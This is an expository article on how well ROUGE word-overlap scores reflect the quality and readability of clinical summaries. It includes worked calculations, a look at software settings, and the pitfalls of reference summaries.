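# ROUGE scores and clinicians' judgements of readability in extractive and abstractive clinical summarisation

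## Copied and rewritten clinical summaries

Clinical summarisation condenses the records of a patient's care into a short text, so that doctors and nurses need not read them all. Computer programs do this by copying sentences from the records or by writing new ones. Researchers usually compare the programs with ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), a set of scores based on how many words and phrases a machine-written summary shares with a human-written one. Clinicians can find a high-scoring summary hard to read and a low-scoring one easy, which matters when choosing a program by its published scores.

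The *source notes* are the clinical text the program summarises, such as daily notes, radiology findings or the transcript of a consultation. The program's output is the *candidate summary*, which is compared with a human-written *reference summary*.

### One patient, copied and rewritten

*Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (Shing, Shivade and colleagues, 2021) includes several machine-generated summaries of one randomly chosen patient's medical history. The reference summary, taken from the hospital's discharge summary, listed high blood pressure, high blood fats, acid reflux, chronic kidney disease and stable angina treated with a long-acting nitrate. It gave the patient's usual creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, as 1.3.

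One program copied the relevant sentences but also included nearby text: five daily medicines, Tylenol for gum pain, an inhaler, a son's account of recent prednisone and antibiotics, and a stray "sinus rhythm" at the end. Its summary was more than seventy words long. A second program rewrote that extract as a clean list of four conditions, eleven words including the heading, with the correct creatinine value. A third rewrote the copied sentences one at a time and produced the same list, but gave the creatinine incorrectly as 1.5. All three summaries omitted the angina, which was not in the source notes.

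The reference has 17 words. The 70-word copied version and the clean rewrite each contain 11 of them, so they tie on a simple count of matching words. The rewrite with the wrong creatinine contains 10. Most published scores also take surplus words into account, and on those the copied version would fall well behind the clean rewrite. A doctor would probably find the clean rewrite much easier to read, and would treat the wrong creatinine as a mistake about the patient's kidneys, whereas in the count it is one missing word out of 17.

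The jumble includes isosorbide mononitrate, a nitrate that doctors commonly prescribe for angina, so an attentive reader could guess at the condition that the tidy list leaves out. The count of matching words doesn't reflect this advantage either. If a program had rewritten "ckd with baseline cr 1.3" as "chronic kidney disease, usual creatinine 1.3", the meaning would survive and the phrase would be easier for an outsider to read, but four of the five matching words would be lost.

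### The clinical tasks

Most of the research concerns three kinds of document. One is the discharge summary, which a clinician writes when a patient leaves hospital to record the test results, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a July 2026 study at Imperial College Healthcare in London, describes clinicians searching by hand for this information in electronic records that are about 80% free text. The hardest part to write is the brief hospital course, a paragraph explaining what happened during the stay and why. In *What's in a Summary?*, Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues (2021) collected about 109,000 of these paragraphs from one New York hospital. The average stay produced 19 notes totalling nearly 12,000 words, while the average brief hospital course was about 260 words long.

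Summarising a radiology report is a smaller task. The radiologist's report gives detailed findings, then a short "impression" containing the conclusions the referring doctor needs. The program has to write the impression from the findings.

For consultation notes, the source is a conversation between patient and clinician. *The digital scribe in clinical practice*, a 2021 review, found six studies that summarised such conversations automatically. Two picked out the most important utterances, so their summaries still read as speech and were quite different from the note a doctor would file. The other four copied some text and generated the rest, using neural networks that large language models have since replaced.

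*Patient Information Summarization in Clinical Settings* (Keszthelyi, Gaudet-Blavignac and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 128 articles from 2005 to 2022. Intensive care and radiology were the most common settings. Thirteen articles used extractive methods and 19 used abstractive ones. Very few articles compared one proposed system with another, and only 11 described a system in clinical use.

### Extractive, abstractive and mixed methods

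An extractive summary consists of sentences or fragments copied from the source notes. An abstractive summary restates the content in new words and is now usually written with a large language model.

Copying has a clinical advantage, since a reader can trace each sentence back to the note it came from and check it in context. It also adds nothing that the notes did not contain. But it can remove the context that made a sentence clear. A copied "this" or "he" may refer to something that was not copied, and two sentences from different days may appear side by side with nothing to connect them.

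Abstractive programs can repair such breaks, merge repeated facts and drop irrelevant ones, but they can also add statements that the notes don't support. In the experiments of Shing and colleagues, the most common addition by the language model BART was the phrase "no family history", usually where the doctor had written some version of "non-contributory". The phrase was sometimes followed by a heart condition that the notes did not mention. BART dates from 2019, and the error rates of such models are a poor guide to those of current ones. But a fluent line with one wrong value, as in the creatinine example, is still the kind of error to look for in any rewritten summary.

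Mixed methods are meant to combine the benefits of copying and rewriting. Shing and colleagues extracted sentences and had a second model rewrite them, so that a clinician who doubted the rewritten version could go back to the extract and then to the original notes. Pointer-generator networks, used in four of the conversation studies, produce a summary word by word, either copying each word from the source or generating a new one.

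Doctors also combine copying with rewriting. When Adams and colleagues compared brief hospital courses with the source notes, 89% of the shared fragments were one or two words long, a sign of heavy rewriting. The remaining 11% were very long, and the longest usually came first, because clinicians tend to paste in an opening line about the patient's age, history and complaint from an earlier note. A program that copies the right opening line will therefore match the start of many reference summaries almost word for word.

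Nearly all recent hospital studies test large language models that write new text, but new extractive methods were still appearing in September 2026.

### What ROUGE counts and where it came from

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the candidate shares with the reference. ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams, or pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If the reference is "ckd with baseline cr 1.3" and the candidate is "baseline cr 1.3 with ckd", all five words match, but only two of the four bigrams do, and the longest common sequence is three words. All three measures compare the candidate only with the reference, without using the source notes or a reader's judgement.

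Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate news summaries at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Assessors there had been judging summaries by hand, and even a simple manual evaluation on that scale, with a few questions about language and content, would have taken more than 3,000 hours. A year earlier, Lin and Hovy had tested a forerunner in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, on the assumption that a summary is better the closer it is to a professional's. They ranked the systems from the 2001 contest by the single words their summaries shared with the human-written ones, leaving out very common words, and compared this ranking with the assessors'. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order.

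That impressive agreement concerns only content, because Lin and Hovy tested their counts only against the assessors' ratings of how much of the reference's content a summary covered. The assessors' software had separate scales for grammar, cohesion and coherence. At NIST's DUC 2004, the organisers then scored four of the five tasks solely with ROUGE.

Pitler, Louis and Nenkova (2010) reported in *Automatic Evaluation of Linguistic Quality in Multi-Document Summarization* that most systems still built their summaries from complete source sentences. Because such systems copy from the same articles, their wording varies little, and a difference in word overlap probably reflects a difference in which facts they picked. When systems choose their own words, low overlap may mean missing facts or just different phrasing. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Evaluation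 of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, where they write that overlap scores may be adequate for simple extracts but inadequate for abstractive summaries.

### Why clinical researchers adopted it

Clinicians' time is scarce and expensive, and rating a summary properly means reading the source notes too. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six language models at Lausanne University Hospital. They wanted clinicians to judge the summaries of 40 discharge letters, but found this "infeasible" for lack of time and experts. They used a version of ROUGE with a penalty for length.

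The other attraction is that hospitals already hold the references. Every discharge summary is a human-written summary of a stay, and every radiology report includes an impression, so a researcher with access to the records can score thousands of candidate summaries without asking anyone to write new references. Adams and colleagues call the brief hospital course a "proxy" reference and warn that such paragraphs often leave out important information or contain errors.

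ROUGE is still routinely used to evaluate clinical summaries. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (2025) used it as the standard metric and reported a ROUGE-1 of 0.25 against physicians' summaries. Some studies also include clinician review on a smaller scale. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (September 2026) paired ROUGE with physician review, and for *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* (2024), five radiologists evaluated and edited impressions for 60 chest scans.

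### Resemblance, correctness and readability

ROUGE counts matching words, but these four papers interpret the score differently. Shing and colleagues used ROUGE-L as a proxy for fluency. The radiology study described it as a measure of semantic similarity, while the 2025 discharge study treated ROUGE as a measure of syntactic similarity. In the cardiac surgery study, a higher ROUGE score suggests that the summary captured more of the reference's information.

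ROUGE directly measures only how closely a summary resembles the reference, and even good clinical writing can score low. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), physicians' notes had a ROUGE-2 of 0.088, compared with 0.322 for the LLM-generated notes.

To check whether a candidate summary's content is right, someone has to compare it with the source notes, and ideally with the facts about the patient. The reference summary is an imperfect guide, because a candidate that reported the angina in the example above would have matched it better, even though nothing in the available notes supported the angina. Shing and colleagues would call such a statement factual but not faithful, and they argue that faithfulness matters more in a clinic.

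Readability is a reader's judgement of how easy a text is to follow, regardless of whether it is correct. Researchers usually measure it by asking readers to score the text on a scale, but they often don't measure it at all. Croxford and colleagues found that evaluations of language models include readability under "fluency", which many researchers assume is adequate while they concentrate on content.

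There is evidence that summaries with better content are not necessarily more readable. Pitler and colleagues used assessors' ratings of 35 systems that had summarised news for the 2006 Document Understanding Conference (DUC). The systems are long out of use, and the assessors were not clinicians. Systems with better content did not have significantly better language on any of the five scales. The correlation with content was 0.02 for grammar, 0.09 for structure and −0.40 for avoiding repetition. The only system to average above 3.5 out of 5 for structure was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the latest article. Copied text can read well when the sentences stay together in their original order, but problems arise when a program collects them from many different places.

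Adams and colleagues found something similar in hospital notes. They built two sets of summaries from source sentences, using the reference summaries to choose them. The first set kept the order of the reference, and the second followed the dates of the notes. ROUGE-2 was 0.30 for both sets, and ROUGE-1 was 0.52 for the first and 0.48 for the second. They then trained a model to tell a summary from a shuffled copy of itself, which is easier when the sentences follow on from one another. It succeeded 75% of the time on the first set and 54% on the second, close to the 50% expected from guessing. No clinician rated these summaries, so the result is only indirect evidence about readability. But it shows that two summaries can have nearly the same ROUGE scores when one is in a sensible order and the other is close to random.

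A few clinical studies ask about readability separately. *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* (2025) first compared real discharge summaries with their own source notes and got a ROUGE-1 of only 28%. It concluded that human judges were more suitable, and had a clinical informatics fellow and a medical student answer one question about preference and one about readability.

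### Choosing from a table of scores

Comparisons of systems are more often like the one in *A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (2026), which tests a new extractive model against two older methods. One copies the first three sentences, and the other, TextRank, favours sentences that resemble many others in the text.

| Method | Chest X-ray reports, ROUGE-1 | Chest X-ray reports, ROUGE-2 | Chest X-ray reports, ROUGE-L | Brief hospital courses, ROUGE-1 |
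|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 0.1728 | 0.0773 | 0.1482 | 0.2062 |
| TextRank | 0.1829 | 0.0762 | 0.1600 | 0.1353 |
| New model | 0.1741 | 0.0773 | 0.1499 | 0.2682 |

The new model looks like the best choice for hospital courses, though some of its lead may come from copying more text. It kept the top 30% of sentences, with a minimum of three, so on a long set of notes it could copy far more than the method that always copies three. On X-ray reports it scores about the same as that method, and TextRank is slightly ahead on two of the three scores.

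The length penalty also changed the ranking of the six models in Lausanne. On plain ROUGE, Meditron3 ranked first (0.287) and Llama3.1 fourth (0.180). With the penalty, Llama3.1 ranked first and Meditron3 third, but the margins were small and the confidence intervals overlapped.

A hospital choosing between the new extractive model and a language model that writes its own sentences would have to decide whether a table like this one, in which every column measures word overlap, is enough reason to pick either.

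## Calculating ROUGE, with a worked example

A ROUGE score in a results table is usually an average over many summaries. Each summary's score comes from counting, which can be done by hand for a short text. Researchers first have to decide what counts as a word, where sentences end and how to treat summaries of different lengths. They make these decisions differently, often by accepting their software's defaults.

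### ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 belong to a family called ROUGE-N, where N is the length of the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. The calculation gives three results:

Recall: R = M / r

Precision: P = M / c

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here r is the number of n-grams in the reference summary, c is the number in the candidate summary, and M is the number of matches. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the candidate. Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also appear in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average would be. It simplifies to 2M / (r + c), which is quicker to calculate by hand.

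Each different n-gram adds to M the smaller of two counts, which are the number of times it occurs in the reference and the number of times it occurs in the candidate. If "with" appears twice in the reference and once in the candidate, it adds one to M. The formula is M = Σ min(a, b), where a and b are the two counts for an n-gram, min takes the smaller, and Σ adds the results for every different n-gram.

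### ROUGE-L and ROUGE-Lsum

ROUGE-L replaces the number of matches with L, the number of words in the longest common sequence. Recall is L / r and precision is L / c, where r and c are now the numbers of words in the reference and the candidate. F1 is 2L / (r + c). ROUGE-L doesn't use n-grams of a fixed length, although Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) list it among the n-gram scores in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*.

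Lin's 2004 formula for ROUGE-L also includes β, which sets the weight of recall relative to precision: F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P). With β = 1, this is the ordinary F1. The early news contests used a very large β, so the score was effectively recall alone.

ROUGE-Lsum applies the same idea sentence by sentence. The program takes one sentence of the reference and finds its longest common sequence with each sentence of the candidate. It then marks every word of the reference sentence that belongs to at least one of those sequences. Suppose the reference sentence is A B C D E, where each letter is a word, and the candidate has two sentences, A B F G H and A C H I E. The longest common sequences are A B and A C E. Together they cover A, B, C and E, so four of the five words count.

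If U is the number of words marked this way across all the reference's sentences, recall is U / r, precision is U / c and F1 is 2U / (r + c). Google's program also prevents one word in the candidate from matching several words in the reference.

### Three versions of a pneumonia summary

Suppose the reference summary is "Admitted with community acquired pneumonia, treated with ceftriaxone, discharged home." Ceftriaxone is an antibiotic that hospitals give by injection or drip. Without punctuation, the reference summary has ten words and nine bigrams. The calculations below ignore capital letters and leave word endings as they are.

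The first candidate is a scrambled copy: "Treated with ceftriaxone. Discharged home. Admitted with community acquired pneumonia." All ten words match, so ROUGE-1 is 1.00. Eight of the nine bigrams match, with only "pneumonia treated" missing from the candidate, so ROUGE-2 is 8/9, or 0.89. The longest common sequence has five words, either "admitted with community acquired pneumonia" or "treated with ceftriaxone discharged home", so ROUGE-L is 5/10, or 0.50. For ROUGE-Lsum, the program compares the reference with each of the three short sentences separately. Together they cover all ten words, so the score is 1.00.

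A fluent rewording might be "Came in with a lung infection caught outside hospital, improved on IV antibiotics and went home." It has 16 words, of which only "with" and "home" match. Recall is 2/10, precision is 2/16 and the ROUGE-1 F1 is 4/26, or 0.15. No bigram matches, so ROUGE-2 is 0. The two shared words occur in the same order in both texts, so ROUGE-L is also 0.15.

The last candidate is the reference with "not" before "treated". It has 11 words and 10 bigrams. All ten of the reference's words match, giving a ROUGE-1 of 20/21, or 0.95. The extra word breaks up "pneumonia treated", so eight bigrams match and ROUGE-2 is 16/19, or 0.84. ROUGE-L is also 0.95, because the matching sequence can skip "not".

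| Candidate (F1 scores) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-Lsum, sentences split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled copy | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fluent rewording | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Copy with "not" added | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

### Order, synonyms and negation

Word order has no effect on ROUGE-1. It affects ROUGE-2 only where reordering separates adjacent words, so moving whole phrases lowers the score very little. This helps to explain the result in Adams and colleagues' hospital notes, where ROUGE-2 was the same for sentences in a sensible order and in a nearly random one. ROUGE-L is the only score in the table that falls sharply for the scrambled copy, but it would fall just as far for a good summary that began with the treatment. ROUGE-Lsum depends on the order of words within the candidate's sentences, but not on the order of the sentences.

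None of the four scores counts synonyms as matches. One of the rewording's two matches is "with", which both texts happen to use. Its unmatched words include a fair paraphrase ("caught outside hospital"), a loss of detail ("IV antibiotics" for ceftriaxone) and a new claim (that the patient improved, which the reference never mentions). A clinician would treat these very differently, but ROUGE treats them all as unmatched words.

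*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) has a similar example from consultation notes, where "burning chest sensation" might become "heartburn" or "gastroesophageal reflux disease". The three phrases have no words in common. They also aren't quite equivalent, because the first is a symptom and the last is a diagnosis, and a doctor might reasonably object to a program that replaced the symptom with the diagnosis.

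A medical dictionary can recover some of the lost matches. *MEDVOC* (2024) introduced a variant called MedRouge, which first counts the ordinary matches, then looks up the remaining words and bigrams with QuickUMLS, a tool that links phrases to entries in a large medical thesaurus. Different words for the same entry, such as "treatment" and "therapy", then count as a match. This would probably do little for the pneumonia rewording, because "antibiotics" is a broader concept than "ceftriaxone" rather than a synonym.

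Adding "not" lowers ROUGE-1 by 0.05, but any other unmatched word in the same place would lower it equally. For example, "promptly treated with ceftriaxone" gets the same scores as "not treated with ceftriaxone". The ROUGE-2 score of the version with the false statement (0.84) is far above that of the accurate rewording (0) and only slightly below that of the scrambled copy (0.89). Dictionary matching does not help here either.

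### Sentence breaks

The scrambled copy gets a ROUGE-Lsum of 1.00 only if the program splits it into three sentences. Google's *ROUGE score*, the documentation for a Python package that aims to reproduce the original program's results, states that the package ignores line breaks for ROUGE-L but treats them as the ends of sentences for ROUGE-Lsum. Unless the user switches on automatic splitting, a summary on a single line counts as one sentence, which would lower the scrambled copy's score to 0.50. Hugging Face's evaluation library, which runs Google's code, also splits at line breaks, and Google Cloud leaves automatic splitting off by default.

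Hospital notes are awkward for either method because they often have line breaks in the middle of sentences, and many of their lists have no full stops.

Two papers can also report different measures under the name "ROUGE-L". Repro's *SacreROUGE*, which documents a wrapper around the original Perl program, describes sentence splitting as necessary to calculate ROUGE-L faithfully. According to Google, the ROUGE-L in the 2017 paper on pointer-generator networks was also the summary-level kind, which Google's own package calls rougeLsum.

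The confusion continues in current clinical work. In *Overview of BioASQ 2026*, Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026) report ROUGE-Lsum scores from a contest in summarising clinical case reports in 15 languages. They labelled the scores "R-L" and described the metric as a "sentence-level variant", which is Google's term for ordinary ROUGE-L. Anyone comparing those figures with another paper's ROUGE-L needs to read the note under the table.

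### Word endings and common words

Stemming cuts words back to a common stem before the comparison, so that "discharge" and "discharged" match. Most packages use a set of rules called the Porter stemmer. Without stemming, the candidate "Admission for community acquired pneumonia, treatment with ceftriaxone, discharge home" matches the pneumonia reference on six of its ten words, and ROUGE-1 is 0.60. With stemming, "discharge" also matches and the score rises to 0.70. "Admission" still does not match "admitted", because the two have different stems. "Treatment" does not match "treated", because the rules remove "-ment" only from longer words.

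Stemming is optional. It is off by default in the TorchMetrics package, according to Lightning AI's documentation, *ROUGE Score*, and in Google Cloud. But the sample command Google provides for its own package turns it on. Two researchers could therefore both follow the documentation and get different scores for the same summaries.

Stop words are very common words, such as "with" and "the", that an evaluator may remove before counting. The original program had an optional list of about 600. Google left this feature out, partly because the list included numbers and the names of days and months, which matter in some texts and certainly in hospital records. Many stop-word lists also contain "not". If an evaluator removed both "with" and "not" from the pneumonia example, the version that denies the treatment would be identical to the reference and would score 1.00 on every measure.

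Some evidence still favours removing stop words. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) describes a study by Graham that tried many ROUGE settings on summaries from the 2004 Document Understanding Conference. ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and without stop words was among the settings that agreed best with human assessment. But those were news summaries by systems now more than twenty years old, and the assessors were not clinicians judging readability.

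### Numbers, symbols and abbreviations

By default, TorchMetrics replaces every character that is not a letter or a digit with a space, as Lightning AI documents. A creatinine of 1.3 therefore becomes two words, "1" and "3". If the candidate gives 1.5 instead, as one of the programs in the previous section did, the "1" still matches and the wrong value gets half the credit. "0.5 mg" and "5.0 mg" both become a "0", a "5" and "mg", so ROUGE-1 is 1.00 despite the tenfold error in dose. ROUGE-2 would be 0, because the order of the words has changed.

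Symbols disappear, so "troponin +" and "troponin −", a positive and a negative result on a blood test for heart damage, both become "troponin". Likewise, "<7" and ">7" both become "7". An evaluator can avoid this by supplying a different rule for dividing the text, but splitting only at spaces leaves punctuation attached to the words. As a result, "pneumonia," with a comma no longer matches "pneumonia." with a full stop, and the ROUGE-1 of the scrambled copy drops from 1.00 to 0.80.

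Google's package keeps only digits and the letters a to z, so it splits words at accented letters. The French "fièvre" (fever) becomes "fi" and "vre". It removes Greek and Russian words entirely, which may explain an odd pattern in the results that Nentidis and colleagues published. In Spanish, the leading team's ROUGE-Lsum was 0.31, well below its ROUGE-1 of 0.47, and the other languages in the Latin alphabet had similar gaps. In Greek the two scores were 0.30 and 0.31, and in Russian the top-ranked team had 0.28 and 0.29. This is a guess, but the program may have compared little more than the numbers and Latin abbreviations left in each text, and the two scores would then be close because there would be few words to get out of order.

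Abbreviations are common in clinical notes, and ROUGE does not expand them. "Hx of SOB" and "history of shortness of breath" mean the same, but they share only the word "of", which gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.25. In the pneumonia example, a candidate could use the standard abbreviation CAP for community acquired pneumonia: "Admitted with CAP, treated with ceftriaxone, discharged home." The meaning is unchanged, but ROUGE-1 is 0.78, compared with 0.95 for the version in which the treatment is wrongly negated.

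Spelling out abbreviations is one of the simplest ways to make a note easier for an outsider to follow, but a program that does this loses matches if the reference is full of abbreviations. The evaluator can expand the abbreviations in both texts before scoring, but some are ambiguous. "MS" may be multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and a wrong expansion could add or remove matches.

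### Length and multiple references

Adding text to a candidate can never lower its recall. A candidate that contained the whole pneumonia reference followed by 30 irrelevant words would have a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40. The jumbled extract and the clean rewrite in the previous section are a real example. Both have a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.65, but the extract's F1 is about 0.25 and the rewrite's is 0.79.

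A table that gives one number per system therefore needs to state whether it is recall, precision or F1. Many papers report F1, but Google Cloud describes its own tool's score as recall. Hou and colleagues published all three separately for ten patient summaries, which lets a reader check whether a gain came from extra length. Training a language model on the hospital's own reports raised its ROUGE-1 F1 from 0.161 to 0.352. Five physicians later rated the letters the project also produced for correctness, completeness, local style and practical benefit, but not for readability.

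Some evaluators cut every candidate to the same number of words before scoring. This removes the advantage of length, but it may also cut the follow-up plan, which often comes last in a discharge summary.

When there are several references for the same notes, the evaluator can average the scores or keep the best one. Suppose a second doctor had summarised the pneumonia case as "Came in with lung infection, given IV antibiotics, went home." Nine of those ten words appear in the fluent rewording, so its ROUGE-1 against this reference is 0.69. It scored 0.15 against the original reference, so its average is 0.42 and its best score is 0.69. Lightning AI keeps the best score by default. The choice of reference, which the next section covers, can evidently matter more than any of the settings here.

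### Software errors and unreported settings

Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE. Only about one in twenty listed the settings, and about one in five gave enough information for others to reproduce the scores. Grusky also tested ROUGE packages against the original program and found that roughly three quarters of the papers' references to a package were to one that produced incorrect scores. Most papers named no package, so it is nearly impossible to tell which published scores are wrong.

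The review covers language research in general, but clinical researchers use the same packages. The packages Grusky tested include Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), which is still the latest version, so that part of the review remains current for its users.

Reporting was still poor a year later. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) examined every automatic metric, including ROUGE, in a survey of papers from two language-technology conferences, INLG and ACL. These papers disclosed the software library for 34.2% of the metrics at INLG and 42.6% at ACL. The survey recommends publishing the version, the rule for dividing text into words and any other text preparation, and releasing the summaries so that others can rescore them.

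*MEDVOC* reports its settings briefly, by naming the original ROUGE program and printing the exact options, "-c 95 -2 -1 -U -r 1000 -n 4 -w 1.2 -a". There is no "-m", so the program did not stem the words, and no "-s", so it kept the stop words. With "-r 1000", it drew 1,000 random resamples of the results to estimate a 95% confidence interval.

Newer metrics have not solved the problem. *AllSummedUp* (2025) re-ran a range of summarisation metrics in a single framework and found that their performance sometimes differed considerably from the published figures. The metrics that agreed best with human judgements also needed the most computing power, and some gave results that varied with the model or computer set-up. ROUGE gives the same score every time when the software and settings are the same.

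The safest way to compare systems is to obtain their summaries and score them all with one package and one set of options. A setting that affects every system equally may leave their order unchanged, but a difference in settings between two papers can be mistaken for a difference between two systems. It also helps to test the package first on a text short enough to score by hand. In Lightning AI's example, "My name is John" scored against "Is your name John" should give 0.75 for ROUGE-1, 0 for ROUGE-2 and 0.50 for ROUGE-L. The scrambled pneumonia summary is a useful second test, because a ROUGE-Lsum of 0.50 instead of 1.00 means the program has not split the sentences.

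## Choosing the reference summary

In the pneumonia example, the fluent rewording scored 0.15 against one doctor's reference and 0.69 against another's, with the same software and settings. A ROUGE score depends on the reference as much as on the candidate. The reference can be the discharge summary already on file, a summary written for the evaluation, several such summaries or a checklist of facts. Some researchers appear to have used the source notes, which doesn't work.

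### How far a new reference changes the ranking

*References Matter* (2025) tested how the choice of reference summary affects ROUGE rankings on general texts. One of its collections has 100 news articles with 11 human-written summaries each, plus the output of 20 systems, four of them large language models. The researchers picked one human summary per article at random, ranked the systems by ROUGE against it, and did this 100 times. On average, two rankings had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.51 for ROUGE-1 and 0.62 for ROUGE-L. A correlation of 0.51 means that about one in four pairs of systems swaps order between the two rankings. For some pairs of rankings, the correlation was close to zero.

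In radiology, a change of style alone can have this effect. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite chest X-ray reports in 12 ways, for example by condensing the normal findings or using different terms. Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and found that only six differed in a way that could alter treatment. The researchers then evaluated nine models that write reports from the images, using both versions as references.

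A reference that says "The heart size and mediastinal contours are within normal limits" might be rewritten as "Normal cardiomediastinal silhouette". The two sentences share only the word "normal", so their ROUGE-1 is 0.15. A model that usually writes "cardiomediastinal" gains from the change, and one that lists the heart and mediastinum separately loses. On RadCliQ-v1, a radiology metric that relies partly on matching clinical terms, the model Libra clearly beat the model CheXOne with the original references. With the 12 rewritten sets of references, Libra clearly lost on six, tied on four and won on two.

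The order of some models changed under all nine metrics in the study, including ROUGE-L. When Jeong and colleagues counted only reversals that also changed the statistical conclusion, this still happened under seven metrics, including ROUGE-L. These models describe images rather than summarise text, and the radiologists rated realism and clinical equivalence, not readability. But an impression written from findings is the same kind of document as these descriptions, and radiologists' habits vary in the same ways in both.

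### Why the source notes cannot be the reference

Yerramsetty and Fathima (2025), in *Multi-Label Clinical Text Eligibility Classification and Summarization System*, tried three ways of extracting sentences from patient records to help researchers decide who could join a clinical trial. ROUGE precision was between 0.95 and 1.00 and recall between 0.17 and 0.26. They treat the high precision as a sign of relevant content. They mention reference summaries but do not say where these came from, and they describe the records as having eligibility labels, not summaries. Comparing each extract with its source record would give scores like these.

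Every word of an extract also occurs in its source, so the number of matches, M, equals the length of the extract, c. Precision, M / c, is therefore 1. Recall is M / r, which equals c / r, where r is now the length of the whole record. A recall of 0.22 means that the program kept 22% of the record's words.

ROUGE-L gives the same result if the sentences stay in their original order, because the whole extract is then a subsequence of the source. ROUGE-2 precision is slightly lower because, where the program joins two sentences from different places, the last word of one and the first word of the next form a bigram that the source may not contain. The published figures fit this closely. An extractor that favours sentences with frequent words had a precision of 1.00 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and 0.99 on ROUGE-2.

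If the source record is used as the reference summary, sentences picked at random from it score as well as the most important ones, provided the total length is the same. A program that copied the entire record would score 1.00. Rewriting can only lower precision, even when it makes the text easier to read. Clinicians would score badly too, since the real discharge summaries in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization* had very low ROUGE scores against their own source notes.

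Comparing a summary with its source is a reasonable way to check its facts or measure how much it copies, but the result doesn't measure the summary's quality.

### Discharge summaries already on file

Routine discharge summaries are free and plentiful, and they follow the hospital's own conventions. Jeong and colleagues argue that references should follow those conventions when a hospital is considering a system for its own use, since keeping to local style may be part of what makes a report good.

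Discharge summaries are weak references because busy people wrote them for another purpose. Adams and colleagues call them "silver-standard". *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) cites 2007 findings that test results were missing from 33–63% of discharge summaries, discharge medicines from 2–40% and the hospital course from 7–22%. It attributes these omissions to poor search tools, a succession of authors, little training in summarising and lack of time. The figures are nearly twenty years old, but a program still loses precision when it includes an important test result that the physician left out.

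News summarisation has had a similar problem. For years, the reference summaries researchers used were the highlights that news websites printed with their articles. *References Matter* scored these highlights against ten summaries specially written by people, and the highlights did worse than almost every system on the word-overlap metrics.

### Facts that the program never saw

A discharge summary may also contain facts that were not in the notes the program was given. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is, using 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. For each admission, the general-purpose language model Llama-3.3-70B and the medical model Med42-v2-70B each wrote a discharge summary from the patient's notes.

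Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, split the physicians' summaries and the generated ones into single facts. It then labelled each fact by whether the notes fully supported it and whether the other summary also contained it. The notes supported 6,301 of the 33,522 facts in the physicians' summaries (18.8%), compared with 65.4% of the facts in Llama's summaries and 63.5% in Med42's.

The researchers then calculated the overlap between each generated summary and the physician's, separately for supported and unsupported facts:

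Overlap = m / (p + g − m)

Here p is the number of facts in the physician's summary, g is the number in the generated one, and m is the number that match. Because one long fact may correspond to two short ones, m is the average of the matches counted from each summary. For Llama's supported facts, pooled over all admissions, p is 6,301, g is 6,814 and m is about 2,666, which gives a score of 0.26. For unsupported facts, p is 27,221, g is 3,603 and m is 731, which gives 0.02. The published scores, averaged over admissions, were 0.255 for supported facts and 0.030 for unsupported facts with Llama, and 0.236 and 0.026 with Med42.

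ROUGE-L should ideally follow the first kind of overlap, since a summariser's job is to find what matters in the notes. It followed the second kind more closely:

| Model | Correlation of ROUGE-L with overlap on supported facts | Correlation of ROUGE-L with overlap on unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 0.21 | 0.42 |

These rank correlations are calculated across admissions, so they compare the scores of individual summaries rather than models. The pattern was the same for two more models, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B.

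The most likely explanation is that most facts in the reference are unsupported. The physicians' summaries averaged about 168 facts, of which the notes supported about 32, so most of the words a program could match were in the unsupported part. Length may also contribute. ROUGE-L and the overlap on unsupported facts would both tend to fall when the physician's summary is much longer than the program's, and this alone would make them correlate to some extent.

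A fact counted as unsupported may still be correct, because a physician writing a discharge summary draws conclusions, talks to the patient and decides on follow-up that day, and earlier notes may record none of this. The models also received no structured laboratory results or medication orders. For 86 of the admissions, the notes were too long for the models, so the researchers kept only the earliest ones. This does not explain the low figure, because the notes supported even fewer of the physicians' facts (14.3%) in the other 114 admissions.

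A language model assigned the labels under a strict rule that counts a fact as unsupported if even one detail is unsupported. Five clinicians checked 20 of the support labels and agreed with 19. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 797 without seeing the original labels and agreed with 88%. The 18.8% figure could well shift with a different model or rule, but errors on the scale of these disagreements would not turn it into a majority. The study did not include any readability ratings.

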